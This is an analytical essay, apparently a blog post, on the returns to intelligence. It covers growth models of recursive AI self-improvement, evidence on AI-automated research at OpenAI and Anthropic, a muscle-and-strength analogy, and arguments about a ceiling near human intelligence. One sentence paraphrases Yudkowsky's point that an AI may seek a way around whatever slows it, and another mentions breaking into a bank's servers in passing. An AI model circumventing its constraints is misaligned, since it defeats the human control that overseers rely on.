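| 1.5 | 1.11 | 4.0 | 400 |

The last system's intelligence becomes infinite after 20 years. That wouldn't happen in a real system, so in practice α > 1 means that growth outpaces any exponential until something the formula leaves out stops it. After one year the four systems are within 1% of each other, so α is hard to estimate from a short record of progress. The estimate also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because exponential growth in I is linear growth in log I.

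α and k are easy to confuse. A pile with any constant k above one grows exponentially, so α = 1, and a larger k only increases c. α exceeds one only if the return keeps rising or the rounds keep getting shorter.

Hoffman also considers an AI that writes its own software, S, but has to buy its hardware, H. Suppose its intelligence is S^0.6·H^0.6. Improving either input alone gives polynomial growth, but improving both gives infinite growth in finite time, because the exponents add up to 1.2, which is more than 1. The fastest strategy is to spend half the effort on software and half on earning money for hardware, so this AI would take part in the ordinary economy rather than only rewrite its own code.

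### Usefulness without self-improvement, and the reverse

AlphaFold's usefulness to biologists doesn't measure its return on reinvestment, because a program that predicts protein shapes can't design its own successor.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the opposite and more controversial case that AI could automate AI research without becoming much better at most other things. Reed thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that the available text about most jobs describes the work without recording anyone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. For other jobs, he compares current training to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A datacentre full of automated researchers could then keep raising its test scores without learning to run a company. Reed admits that he is partly guessing. His argument is most convincing for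 work like negotiation, where success depends on other people's reactions, and least convincing for mathematics, where a system can check its own answers without outside feedback.

Separately, gains from training can shrink by one measure while growing by another. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power halves an agent's error rate per step, from 4% to 2%, 1% and then 0.5%. Each increase takes ten times as much additional computing power as the last and removes half as many errors. But the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing doubles each time, from 17 to 34, 69 and 138. A plot of the error rate would show sharply diminishing returns, yet for someone who needs a hundred-step job done, the agent may become useful only after the last increase.

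### Estimating the return to AI research

People usually call the loop "recursive self-improvement", though METR (2026) found that some mean any feedback, some mean growth faster than exponential, and some mean full autonomy. Economists who want to measure the loop avoid the problem of units by measuring algorithmic efficiency, A, instead of intelligence. A doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for training a model as good as GPT-2.

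The standard formula comes from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ·A^(1−β).

In the long run, doubling research effort, L, multiplies efficiency, A, by 2^r. Here r = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls r the returns to research and development. If doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

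Suppose AI does all the research. Better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β). This is the earlier growth law with α = 1 + λ − β, so α is above one exactly when r is. When r is just above one, growth can speed up gradually. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

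Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r from past software progress, meaning better performance from the same hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the same feedback against the same diminishing returns. It predicts that soon after automation, AI companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. That would make progress much faster whatever the value of r, but r determines whether progress then keeps accelerating.

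According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, earlier analyses leave such an explosion plausible but uncertain. Some underestimate how fast software has improved, which makes r look too low. They also ignore that some innovations work only at large scale, which may make an explosion look too likely, because researchers may need ever more computing power to keep improving the software.

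The estimates are also sensitive to their data, because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles every 27 months and efficiency every 9, r is 3, but it falls to 1.7 if efficiency doubles every 16 months instead.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could cap the speedup even if r is high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula of the kind Benjamin Jones applies to research. With a mild bottleneck (θ = −0.2), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That figure implies roughly equal weights on researchers and computing power, and with those weights Jones's preferred θ of −1 would cap the speedup at about 2-fold. Most of the disagreement falls between these two figures, and nobody has good evidence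 on the value of θ for AI research.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit that all these estimates leave out. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test some changes before they can think of the next. Teams working in parallel can also duplicate each other's work. If the tools for dividing and combining research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may raise the growth rate only once. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when they start duplicating work.

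*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a rough test: for acceleration to sustain itself without more people or computing power, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper estimates that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. At 14 points a year, even 9% would more than triple research productivity annually. The estimate relies on how much engineers say AI helps them, so the true figure may well be lower.

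Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, has a modern version of k:

R_AI = χ·a/σ.

Here a is how much an improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Gains build on each other when R_AI is above one. A gain of 9% and an added difficulty of 15% give an R_AI of about 0.6.

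Delay matters too, as it did with Fermi's late neutrons. If R_AI were 1.5 and improvements took six months to reach the next system, the extra gains couldn't double faster than about every ten months, however much research went on in between. Companies also learn from each other. If each of two companies had an R_AI of 0.6 by itself and gained another 0.5 from the other's improvements, the pair would have an R_AI of 1.1 and be past the threshold.

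Burtsev points out that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for R_AI to exceed one. A large budget can produce fast progress without a self-improvement loop, and a loop just past the threshold may produce progress too slow to notice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that could have sped up progress without self-improvement.

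### Evidence from inside AI companies

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. They succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to delegate what agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same agents.

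These figures don't measure the speed of progress, because a company can automate half its tasks and still have to wait for the other half. A survey of OpenAI's researchers comes a little closer to measuring it. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but the question is less prone to exaggeration than asking people how much faster they feel.

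The researchers still credit people with most of the ideas. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said every central idea came from a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

METR tried to measure the acceleration at Anthropic in an 11-week investigation, published on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a very uncertain estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The scores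 cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for its findings.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times. METR rightly considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast if faster individuals spend their time waiting for experiments.

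Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this. The doubling is good evidence that the loop exists and has become strong. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether the next improvement in AI will speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, which a single doubling can't show.

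Agents have also done much worse where success is hard to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars. The papers' authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and these reviewers knew that AI had done the writing and may have preferred their own approach. But reviewer bias can't easily explain why the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with over half of their budget for AI use unspent.

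Another test is whether AI agents can improve models at a lower cost than people can. METR estimated that volunteers competing to speed up the training of a small language model spent about $2,500 worth of effort on each 1% gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that AI agents were the better value only up to a budget of $3,300 at most, and that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Both models have since been overtaken, so a new test could give quite different results.

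### When the loop meets the outside world

Amodei argues that slow experiments, missing data and human rules would still delay change if intelligence produced more intelligence in a loop, contrary to those who expect such a loop to transform the world in days. Intelligence could grow very quickly while each further increase became less valuable.

This is a good reply about medicine, where a new drug needs a clinical trial, but a weaker one about work done entirely on computers, such as finding a new way to break into a bank's servers, which needs no such trial. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI may look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas a pile of uranium won't try to push a control rod back out.

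## How far the comparison with muscle holds

Muscle is a much simpler input than intelligence, and researchers have measured what people gain from having more of it. The reader of *Returns to intelligence* who brought up the 400-pound lift only wanted an example of doing something new, but we can also use it to trace, step by step, how the size of a person's muscles affects their pay.

### How much a larger muscle lifts

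A muscle's fibres pull along its length, and fibres lying side by side add their forces together. A longer muscle can shorten further and faster, but the extra length doesn't add force, just as a longer chain is no stronger than a short one. Force therefore depends on cross-section, and Stronger by Science, a website about strength training, describes the relationship as almost perfectly one to one.

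Mass depends on volume instead. If a person were twice as tall with the same proportions, their muscles would have four times the cross-section and eight times the mass. Strength S grows with the square of length and mass M with the cube, so

S = a·M^(2/3),

where a is a constant. Doubling the mass multiplies the lift by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If someone with 60 pounds of muscle can lift 252 pounds, a larger person of the same shape with 120 pounds of muscle can lift 400. The first 60 pounds of muscle provide 4.2 pounds of lift each and the next 60 only about 2.5 each. The larger person can lift every load between 252 and 400 pounds that the smaller one can't, even though the return per pound of muscle has fallen.

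World records fit this rule well. *Methodological Report* (1999) reports that record lifts grow with body mass to the power 0.64 in Olympic weightlifting and 0.65 in powerlifting. *Gender- and height-related limits of muscle strength in world weightlifting champions* (2000) uses height instead, which is a better test of the geometry because fat makes people heavier but not taller. The champions' lifts grew with height to the power 2.16, close to the power of 2 that the rule predicts.

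Other data give lower exponents. *Allometric modeling does not determine a dimensionless power function ratio* (Batterham and George) found 0.47 for the medallists at the 1995 world weightlifting championships, though a simple power law fitted their results badly. *An allometric large-scale analysis of the observed performance limits and sex differences* (Montenegro, Wicker and Donath, 2026) analysed 457,471 powerlifters from drug-tested competitions and found 0.55 for men and 0.50 for women. At 0.55, doubling body mass would raise a 252-pound lift to only 369 pounds.

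These studies used body mass, not muscle mass, and Montenegro and colleagues point out that very heavy lifters carry proportionally more fat. In the squat, lifters also have to raise their own bodies. The low exponents therefore don't show that muscle itself yields less strength than the geometry predicts. Montenegro and colleagues also argue that the exponent falls as lifters approach the limits of human performance. The evidence for this is fairly good among women, whose exponent fell to 0.42 for the top 20 in each weight class. Among men it fell only to 0.53, a change no larger than the margin of error.

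Returns to body mass may even increase at first. Peyen, Nuermaimaiti and Cunningham (2025), in *Discussing Diminishing Returns*, argue that vital organs may leave a very light person with little mass for muscle. They fitted an S-shaped curve to powerlifting totals and found increasing returns for men below 53 kg when they gave unusually light and heavy lifters more influence on the fit. Without this adjustment, the turning point was about 34 kg, and hardly any grown man is that light.

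### What training adds

The two-thirds rule compares people of different sizes. When an adult trains, their bones stay the same length and their muscles mostly get thicker, so strength should grow faster than the rule predicts. *What makes long-term resistance-trained individuals so strong?* (Maden-Wilkinson, Balshaw and colleagues, 2019) compared the thighs of 16 young men who had trained heavily for about four years with those of 52 untrained men. The trained men had 56% more muscle, from a 41% larger cross-section and 11% longer fibres. The rule predicts that they would be about 35% stronger, but they were 60% stronger.

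If that comparison is a good guide, someone who trains needs about 60% more muscle, not twice as much, to go from 252 to 400 pounds. It may not be a perfect guide, because six of the trained men were national-level rugby players, who were probably stronger than average before they started training.

Strength also depends on how well the nervous system uses the muscle. The trained men's 60% advantage came from three factors: a 41% larger muscle cross-section, 9% more force per square centimetre, and 4% more leverage at the knee (1.41 × 1.09 × 1.04 ≈ 1.60). The 9% includes any improvement in how strongly the nerves activate the muscle, as well as changes in the muscle tissue. So the nervous system explains only a small part of the long-term difference on this test, a simple push against a fixed strap. It probably explains more of the difference in a barbell lift, which takes coordination.

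How fully people can activate their muscles matters more in the first weeks of training. In *Greater Neural Adaptations following High- vs. Low-Load Resistance Training*, one group trained for six weeks with 80% of the most they could lift and another with 30%, both until they could do no more repetitions. Muscles grew equally in both groups, but the group lifting heavier weights gained more strength and learned to activate their muscles more fully.

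Researchers disagree about how closely strength gains follow muscle growth. Biolayne's *Are Strength Gains Primarily Driven by Muscle Growth?* describes a 15-week study by Marques and colleagues that tracked each man's progress. Strength gains correlated at about 0.9 with muscle growth and less than 0.6 with nerve activation. But any two things that rise steadily over 15 weeks will be highly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. *Task Specificity of Dynamic Resistance Training and Its Transferability*, which pools many studies, found that neither muscle growth nor muscle activity significantly predicted how much strength people gained. However, averages from short studies can easily miss a real effect, and the four-year comparison is better evidence that size matters most in the long run.

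A new lifter's early gains come partly from learning to use the muscle they already have, not just from added size. Similarly, in the comments on the cube, the reader who played chess without a board said the ability came from practice.

### Muscle corresponds to neurons

Intelligence corresponds to strength in this comparison, because both are abilities. Muscle corresponds to whatever produces intelligence, such as neurons or computing power. When the reader called the 400-pound lift a "return to muscle mass", they treated muscle as the input and strength as the result. The two-thirds rule is likewise about how much strength a pound of muscle produces, so it can't be used to estimate how much more a stronger or smarter person gets done.

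The comparison holds for falling returns at this earlier stage. Extra muscle adds less strength per pound in larger bodies, and making an AI model several times larger reduces its prediction error only a little. But the link between size and ability is much weaker for brains. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.2, so size accounts for about 4% of the variation in intelligence. Among the male powerlifters, body mass accounted for 30% of the variation in weight lifted.

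The choice of unit matters for muscle too, even though muscle can be weighed in pounds. Across people of different sizes, strength has diminishing returns to pounds of muscle but roughly constant returns to square centimetres of muscle cross-section.

### What a stronger lift is worth

The value of being strong depends on the work available. *Human Capital Investment and the Gender Division of Labor* (Pitt, Rosenzweig and Hassan, 2010) studies rural Bangladesh, where about two thirds of men farm, pull rickshaws or do other manual work. It measures each man's natural body mass, the part his diet doesn't explain. An increase of one standard deviation raised a man's wage by 7.1%, even though bigger men had less schooling. Among men with equal schooling, bigger men did as well as smaller ones on a reasoning test, so intelligence probably doesn't explain the result.

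The return also varied between jobs. Extra body mass raised pay in the kinds of work that 64% of the men did, while schooling raised pay only in the least strenuous jobs, such as those of clerks and tailors. When Pitt and colleagues accounted for schooling and assumed that body mass had the same return in every job, they could not distinguish its effect from zero, so a single average would have hidden most of the return to strength for the men who used it.

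In the United States, jobs that require strength tend to pay badly. Econlib (2011) quotes a study in which moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of physical skill lowers earnings by $13,600, while the same move in analytical skill raises them by more than $25,000. These figures seem to compare occupations, not individuals. A furniture mover who became weaker wouldn't earn more and might well lose the job. The economist Nicolas Roys found that manual skills are still the most important skills for American men with little education, although "manual" presumably covers skill with the hands as well as strength.

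Machines are a large part of the reason strength pays so little. Raising 400 pounds by one metre takes about 1,800 joules. A thousand such lifts take half a kilowatt-hour, which costs an American household roughly ten cents, though a real motor would waste some energy and the machine itself costs money. Nobody will pay a person much more for a lift than a machine would cost, so strong people can charge a good price only where machines can't easily go, such as up a narrow staircase. Sport is an exception, because spectators pay to see a person do it.

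The lift is as hard for a human body as it was before engines existed. In the threshold model, being able to do it still adds one to the number of things a person can do, but it now adds very little to their total value. Lifting as a whole is still valuable, since nobody could build a skyscraper or load a container ship without it, but one more strong person is worth less than before.

Cheap machines affected skilled workers differently. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo describe machinery and skill as relative complements in the twentieth century, meaning more machinery raised the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. That history is encouraging for clever people, but those machines mostly supplied force. If machines supplied problem-solving as cheaply, people who solve problems for a living could end up in the furniture mover's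 position, even if the world solved far more problems.

### Is strength one thing?

Alexander compares intelligence to strength in reply to people who object that intelligence is too vague an idea to have returns, because it lumps together many different abilities. Strength also covers many abilities. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, we mean that he would do better at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. These abilities tend to go together, so one word can stand for all of them. The word stops being useful when each person is better at some of them, as might be the case with Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Similarly, Einstein was clearly more intelligent than a toddler, but it isn't clear whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

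Alexander supports the comparison with two correlations. Grip strength in one hand correlates at 0.76 with grip strength in the other, and verbal SAT scores correlate at 0.72 with maths scores. The two pairs are poorly matched, because gripping with the left hand and gripping with the right are nearly the same task, while reading a passage and solving an equation are much less alike. If anything, this makes the SAT correlation more impressive. A fairer test would use two quite different feats of strength, such as gripping and squatting, which probably correlate less closely than grip strength in the two hands.

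Strength is a useful summary because hormones, age, illness and exercise affect all of a person's muscles at once. Alexander makes a similar case for intelligence, citing influences shared across mental abilities, including schooling, childhood nutrition and exposure to lead.

Exercise and hormones strengthen many muscles at once, but a machine's abilities needn't have a common cause. A forklift can raise two tons but can't open a jar, and it would be silly to ask whether it is stronger than a car. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* similarly argues that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so we have to break up the idea of intelligence when we apply it to them. Alexander's best evidence on the other side is that GPT-4 beat GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both the verbal and maths parts of the SAT. More computing power and training data seem to improve many abilities together,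 as exercise and hormones do for muscles. The word "intelligence" can therefore summarise the abilities of a series of models built in much the same way, but it might work badly for comparing a chess program with a translation program that has nothing in common with it.

### Lifting together and thinking together

Two people who can each lift 200 pounds can lift a 400-pound crate if both can get a good hold of it. Two people who each understand half of a proof may never understand the whole. If the members of a team have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, they can move a load D when

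s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ D.

If a problem of difficulty d has to fit into one head, a team whose members have abilities A₁, A₂ and so on can solve it only when

max(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) ≥ d.

Adding people to a group raises its total strength much faster than it raises the ability of its best member. A crew of 10,000 can pull about a hundred times as hard as a crew of 100. But if ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. This makes a very able person harder to replace with a crowd than a very strong one.

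However, the two formulas describe kinds of task, and both kinds occur in physical and intellectual work. A hundred children can't open a jar that is too tight for each of them, because only one or two hands fit around the lid. Many intellectual jobs, such as searching an archive or checking a long list of cases, are easy to divide among many people. A group can even work on a hard proof together once somebody has seen how to split it into smaller results.

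I think the difference survives this reply in a weaker form.

Most loads, such as a ton of bricks, are easy to divide among several people, but working out how to divide a hard problem may itself take one very able person.

### Copying a solution

Lifting one crate doesn't make the next one any lighter, but a person who finds a better way to pack crates can tell everyone who packs them. If each lift is worth ten cents, a packing method that saves ten cents a crate is worth a million dollars when people use it on ten million crates, although finding it may have taken no longer than an afternoon of lifting.

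Copying therefore raises the return to solving a problem first, but lowers the return to merely being able to solve it. A second person lifting crates adds as much as the first, as long as there are crates left, but a second person who finds the same packing method adds nothing, because everyone already has it. If a thousand equally able people work on one problem, the world may gain little more than it would have from a few of them.

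Much mental work also resembles lifting because somebody has to do it afresh each time. Diagnosing one patient doesn't tell a doctor what is wrong with the next, and a lawyer can't reuse yesterday's negotiation. In these jobs, copying helps only if one can copy the solver. Nobody can copy a doctor, but a company with enough chips can run many copies of a program that diagnoses patients. Strength can be copied too once it comes from a machine, since factories can build many identical forklifts. But each forklift needs its own steel and motor, while another copy of the program can often run on computers that already exist.

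### Finding a way around a missing input

A person who isn't strong enough to lift 400 pounds can use a pulley. If four lengths of rope share the load, a pull of 100 pounds is enough, ignoring friction, though the person has to pull four feet of rope for every foot the load rises. Once somebody worked out how to exchange distance for force, a lack of muscle mattered less. People can't use strength to make up for a lack of ideas, except by earning money with it to pay someone who has them.

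Alexander uses muscle to explain how an ability can increase itself. Suppose somebody puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still, which he calls a "strength explosion". He wants to show that the idea of an intelligence explosion isn't mystical, and the example does this well. He thinks people have already had small intelligence explosions, such as when they invented writing, or when they added iodine to their diet and gained a few IQ points.

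The box example also shows how strength and intelligence differ. Someone else had to make the steroids and put them in the box, and a strong person who finishes them cannot use strength to invent a better drug. A weak but clever person might get into the box by heating the lid or sawing through the side. In the iodine case, people had to discover for themselves what was missing from their diet and how to supply it.

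The best reply is that finding a substitute takes more than intelligence. A pulley needs rope and something to hang it from, and an engine needs metal, fuel and much earlier knowledge. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine, so the ability to replace muscle was worth little to most of them in their own lifetimes. The people who gain from a substitute also needn't be the ones who were clever enough to find it. A warehouse worker who couldn't design a forklift can learn to drive one and lift far more than the strongest powerlifter.

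## Whether returns run out near the human level

Machines can be far stronger than humans, but some people think human intelligence is much closer to a ceiling. They expect machines to be faster than people and to remember more, but doubt that better thinking will add much to what a capable person can already do, even where nothing else is scarce.

### The case for a ceiling

François Chollet made this argument in a series of posts in March 2026. He thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio, whereas many people picture it as a quantity like height and talk about a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) had defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns from experience. Such a ratio has an upper bound, because no system can learn more from an observation than it contains. Improving intelligence is then like "making the ball rounder", and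 a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Chollet grants that individual people aren't quite at the bound and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these advantages from outside tools.

Noah Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier, that people may be close to the maximum at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from very little data and exercising judgment. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when talking about maths but would sound like a fairly smart, normal man when discussing where to get lunch. An AI could become much better than Tao at maths and still give advice about lunch that isn't much better than a thoughtful person's.

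Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the tasks themselves limit how far AI can surpass people. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks on which AI can outperform people by as much as it has in chess. Many others, they think, have a high irreducible error, which is the part of a prediction error that no reasoner can remove because the outcome is partly random, and people are already near that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

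The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.7. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 on average, one who says 60% scores 0.22, and one who says 70% scores 0.21. The last forecaster gives the correct probability but still has most of the error of someone who knows nothing and says 50%. But p depends on what the forecaster knows. For someone who has seen a good private poll, p might be 0.9, which would lower the best possible average score to 0.09. The minimum error is therefore fixed only for a given set of information, and a smarter forecaster may be better at working out what else to find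 out.

Chaos is a harder limit. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose they grow tenfold a day. If e₀ is today's measurement error and E is the largest error that leaves a forecast useful, the forecast lasts

T = log₁₀(E/e₀) days.

Instruments a thousand times as accurate make e₀ a thousandth as large, which extends the forecast by log₁₀(1,000) = 3 days. Another three days would require another thousandfold improvement. A forecaster who knew the laws of the system perfectly would face the same limit, because it comes from errors in the measurements. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, this is why weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

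Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues more generally that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts faster and better but doesn't produce new facts, and that in complex systems the gaps are hard to fill by reasoning. Amodei's particle physicists are in this position.

Another argument that returns run out near the human level is that intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that natural selection should have kept increasing it until the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. However, many of those drawbacks were specific to bodies. The brain already uses up to a fifth of a person's calories, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but neither limit applies to a data centre. People can also copy a neighbour's fish trap without being clever enough to invent it, so the inventor's own children got only part of the benefit. Evolution may have stopped where extra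 intelligence no longer led to more surviving children, which could be a long way below the point where it stops being useful.

### Efficiency and achievement

Chollet's bound limits how much a mind can learn from each piece of experience, but not how much experience it can get through. Suppose a person learns 80% of what can be learned from an experiment and a machine learns all of it. The machine learns 1.25 times as much per experiment. If it can also study a thousand experiments in the time the person takes to study one, it learns 1,250 times as much, and nearly all of its lead comes from speed.

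It is less clear whether outside tools can give people the same advantages. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replies that a notebook enlarges storage but not working memory. Someone can write down 500 variables but can think about only around seven of them together, and so won't see a pattern that depends on hundreds at once. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which models interactions among many parts of a protein at once and solved a problem that people with supercomputers had failed to solve for decades.

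Towell also relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no method is best on every possible problem. This argument is weaker because the theorem covers all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern, so it doesn't show that people are bad at any problem they are likely to meet. AlphaFold is better evidence, although Chollet could answer that it is one of the outside tools, since people built it and biologists use it. But if anything machines can do counts as something people can do with tools, then by definition machines can never get far ahead of people, and the claim that thinking has a ceiling near the human level loses most of its interest.

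The ball comparison has its own problem, because the value of a little more roundness depends on what the ball is for. Smith describes the mirrors that Zeiss makes for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. A mirror with centimetre-high bumps at that scale would also look perfectly smooth, but it might be useless for making those chips. The same can be true of reasoning, because small differences in reliability per step matter so much in long tasks.

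Even if one task has a ceiling, more intelligence can also be useful on others. If nobody can improve on today's election forecasts, a very intelligent system can design batteries instead. It can also help people prepare for events that chaos makes unpredictable, since a town can build a flood wall without knowing the date of the next flood. This is a good reply to the idea that extra intelligence would be useless, but its strength depends on how many valuable tasks still have room for improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there are many.

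### Smith's three routes to large gains

Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously but still expects AI to raise productivity a great deal. His first reason is that AI can be copied. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, but a company can add AI agents by building another data centre, and it could expand physical work the same way with robots. Each person would then have many more machines working for them, as happened in the industrial revolution.

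Adding copies is like hiring more bakers rather than smarter ones. The gain could be enormous, but it would be a return to the quantity of intelligence, and a shortage of ovens could limit it. In Jones's models and those of Kording and Marinescu, both extra copies and greater intelligence have limited benefits.

Smith's second route is tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down. He says Zeiss' employees couldn't fully explain how they make such good mirrors, because each knows different small tricks and may not notice using them. Chinese refiners of rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate, have spent four decades collecting such tricks, so their competitors struggle to match their costs. An American refiner could record its workers with smart glasses and put sensors all over the plant, and AI could use the data to suggest many small changes. Some would fail, and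 the rest would spread quickly. Companies that are behind would catch up sooner, but Smith notes that companies might then have less reason to invent anything, since others could copy it.

This is plausible but mostly untested. Every suggestion still has to be tried in a real refinery, where a trial might take days and spoil a batch. AI would save the most time if it could use the recordings to reject bad ideas before anyone tried them.

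His third route relies on what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but stable enough for a machine to use. Language may be the first example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation, with little success, and then AI models learned to converse without anybody understanding exactly how. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might contain similar regularities. He thinks groups of people with ordinary computers couldn't find them, because each member has to understand a piece of the pattern and describe it to the others.

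Language models had an unusually large supply of examples to learn from, whereas there have been only a few dozen American recessions. Turbulent air could also be chaotic in exactly the respects that matter. Still, if cloud laws are common, they would be a serious problem for Chollet's view. Smith says this route depends on a computer's capacity to handle data, not on AI being smarter than a person. But a system that solved problems in economics, physics and engineering that no group of people could solve would be more intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the reason.

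### What the mathematics results show

AI's recent results in mathematics are the clearest evidence that people were not near a ceiling in every field. Smith mentions the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra that an AI model disproved in 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents had less to discover for themselves.

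If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, about as many as one person works in 440 years. That fits Chollet's view that machines will owe much of their advantage to things other than intelligence. The hours are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because a 2023 model run for the same number of hours would almost certainly have produced nothing of value.

More ordinary research problems give a better idea of the success rate. First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved without making their solutions public. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported in June that the best model in an earlier round got six or seven of ten problems right. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) sets out the rules for the October round: each human proof ran to at most 12 pages, each of five AI systems had one attempt per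 problem, and about 30 expert referees marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. This tests whether AI can match mathematicians on problems they have already solved. The Navier–Stokes proof went further, because no human had published a solution.

Mathematics is also an especially favourable case for extra intelligence. A theorem has no random component, so there is no irreducible error. There is no need to wait for experiments, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so repeated attempts are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor already allow for some tasks like this in their discussion of chess. The results show that these exceptions include some of the hardest thinking people do, but they provide little evidence about elections.

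### Can AI forecast better than experts?

Forecasting is a fairer test of the prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
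|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

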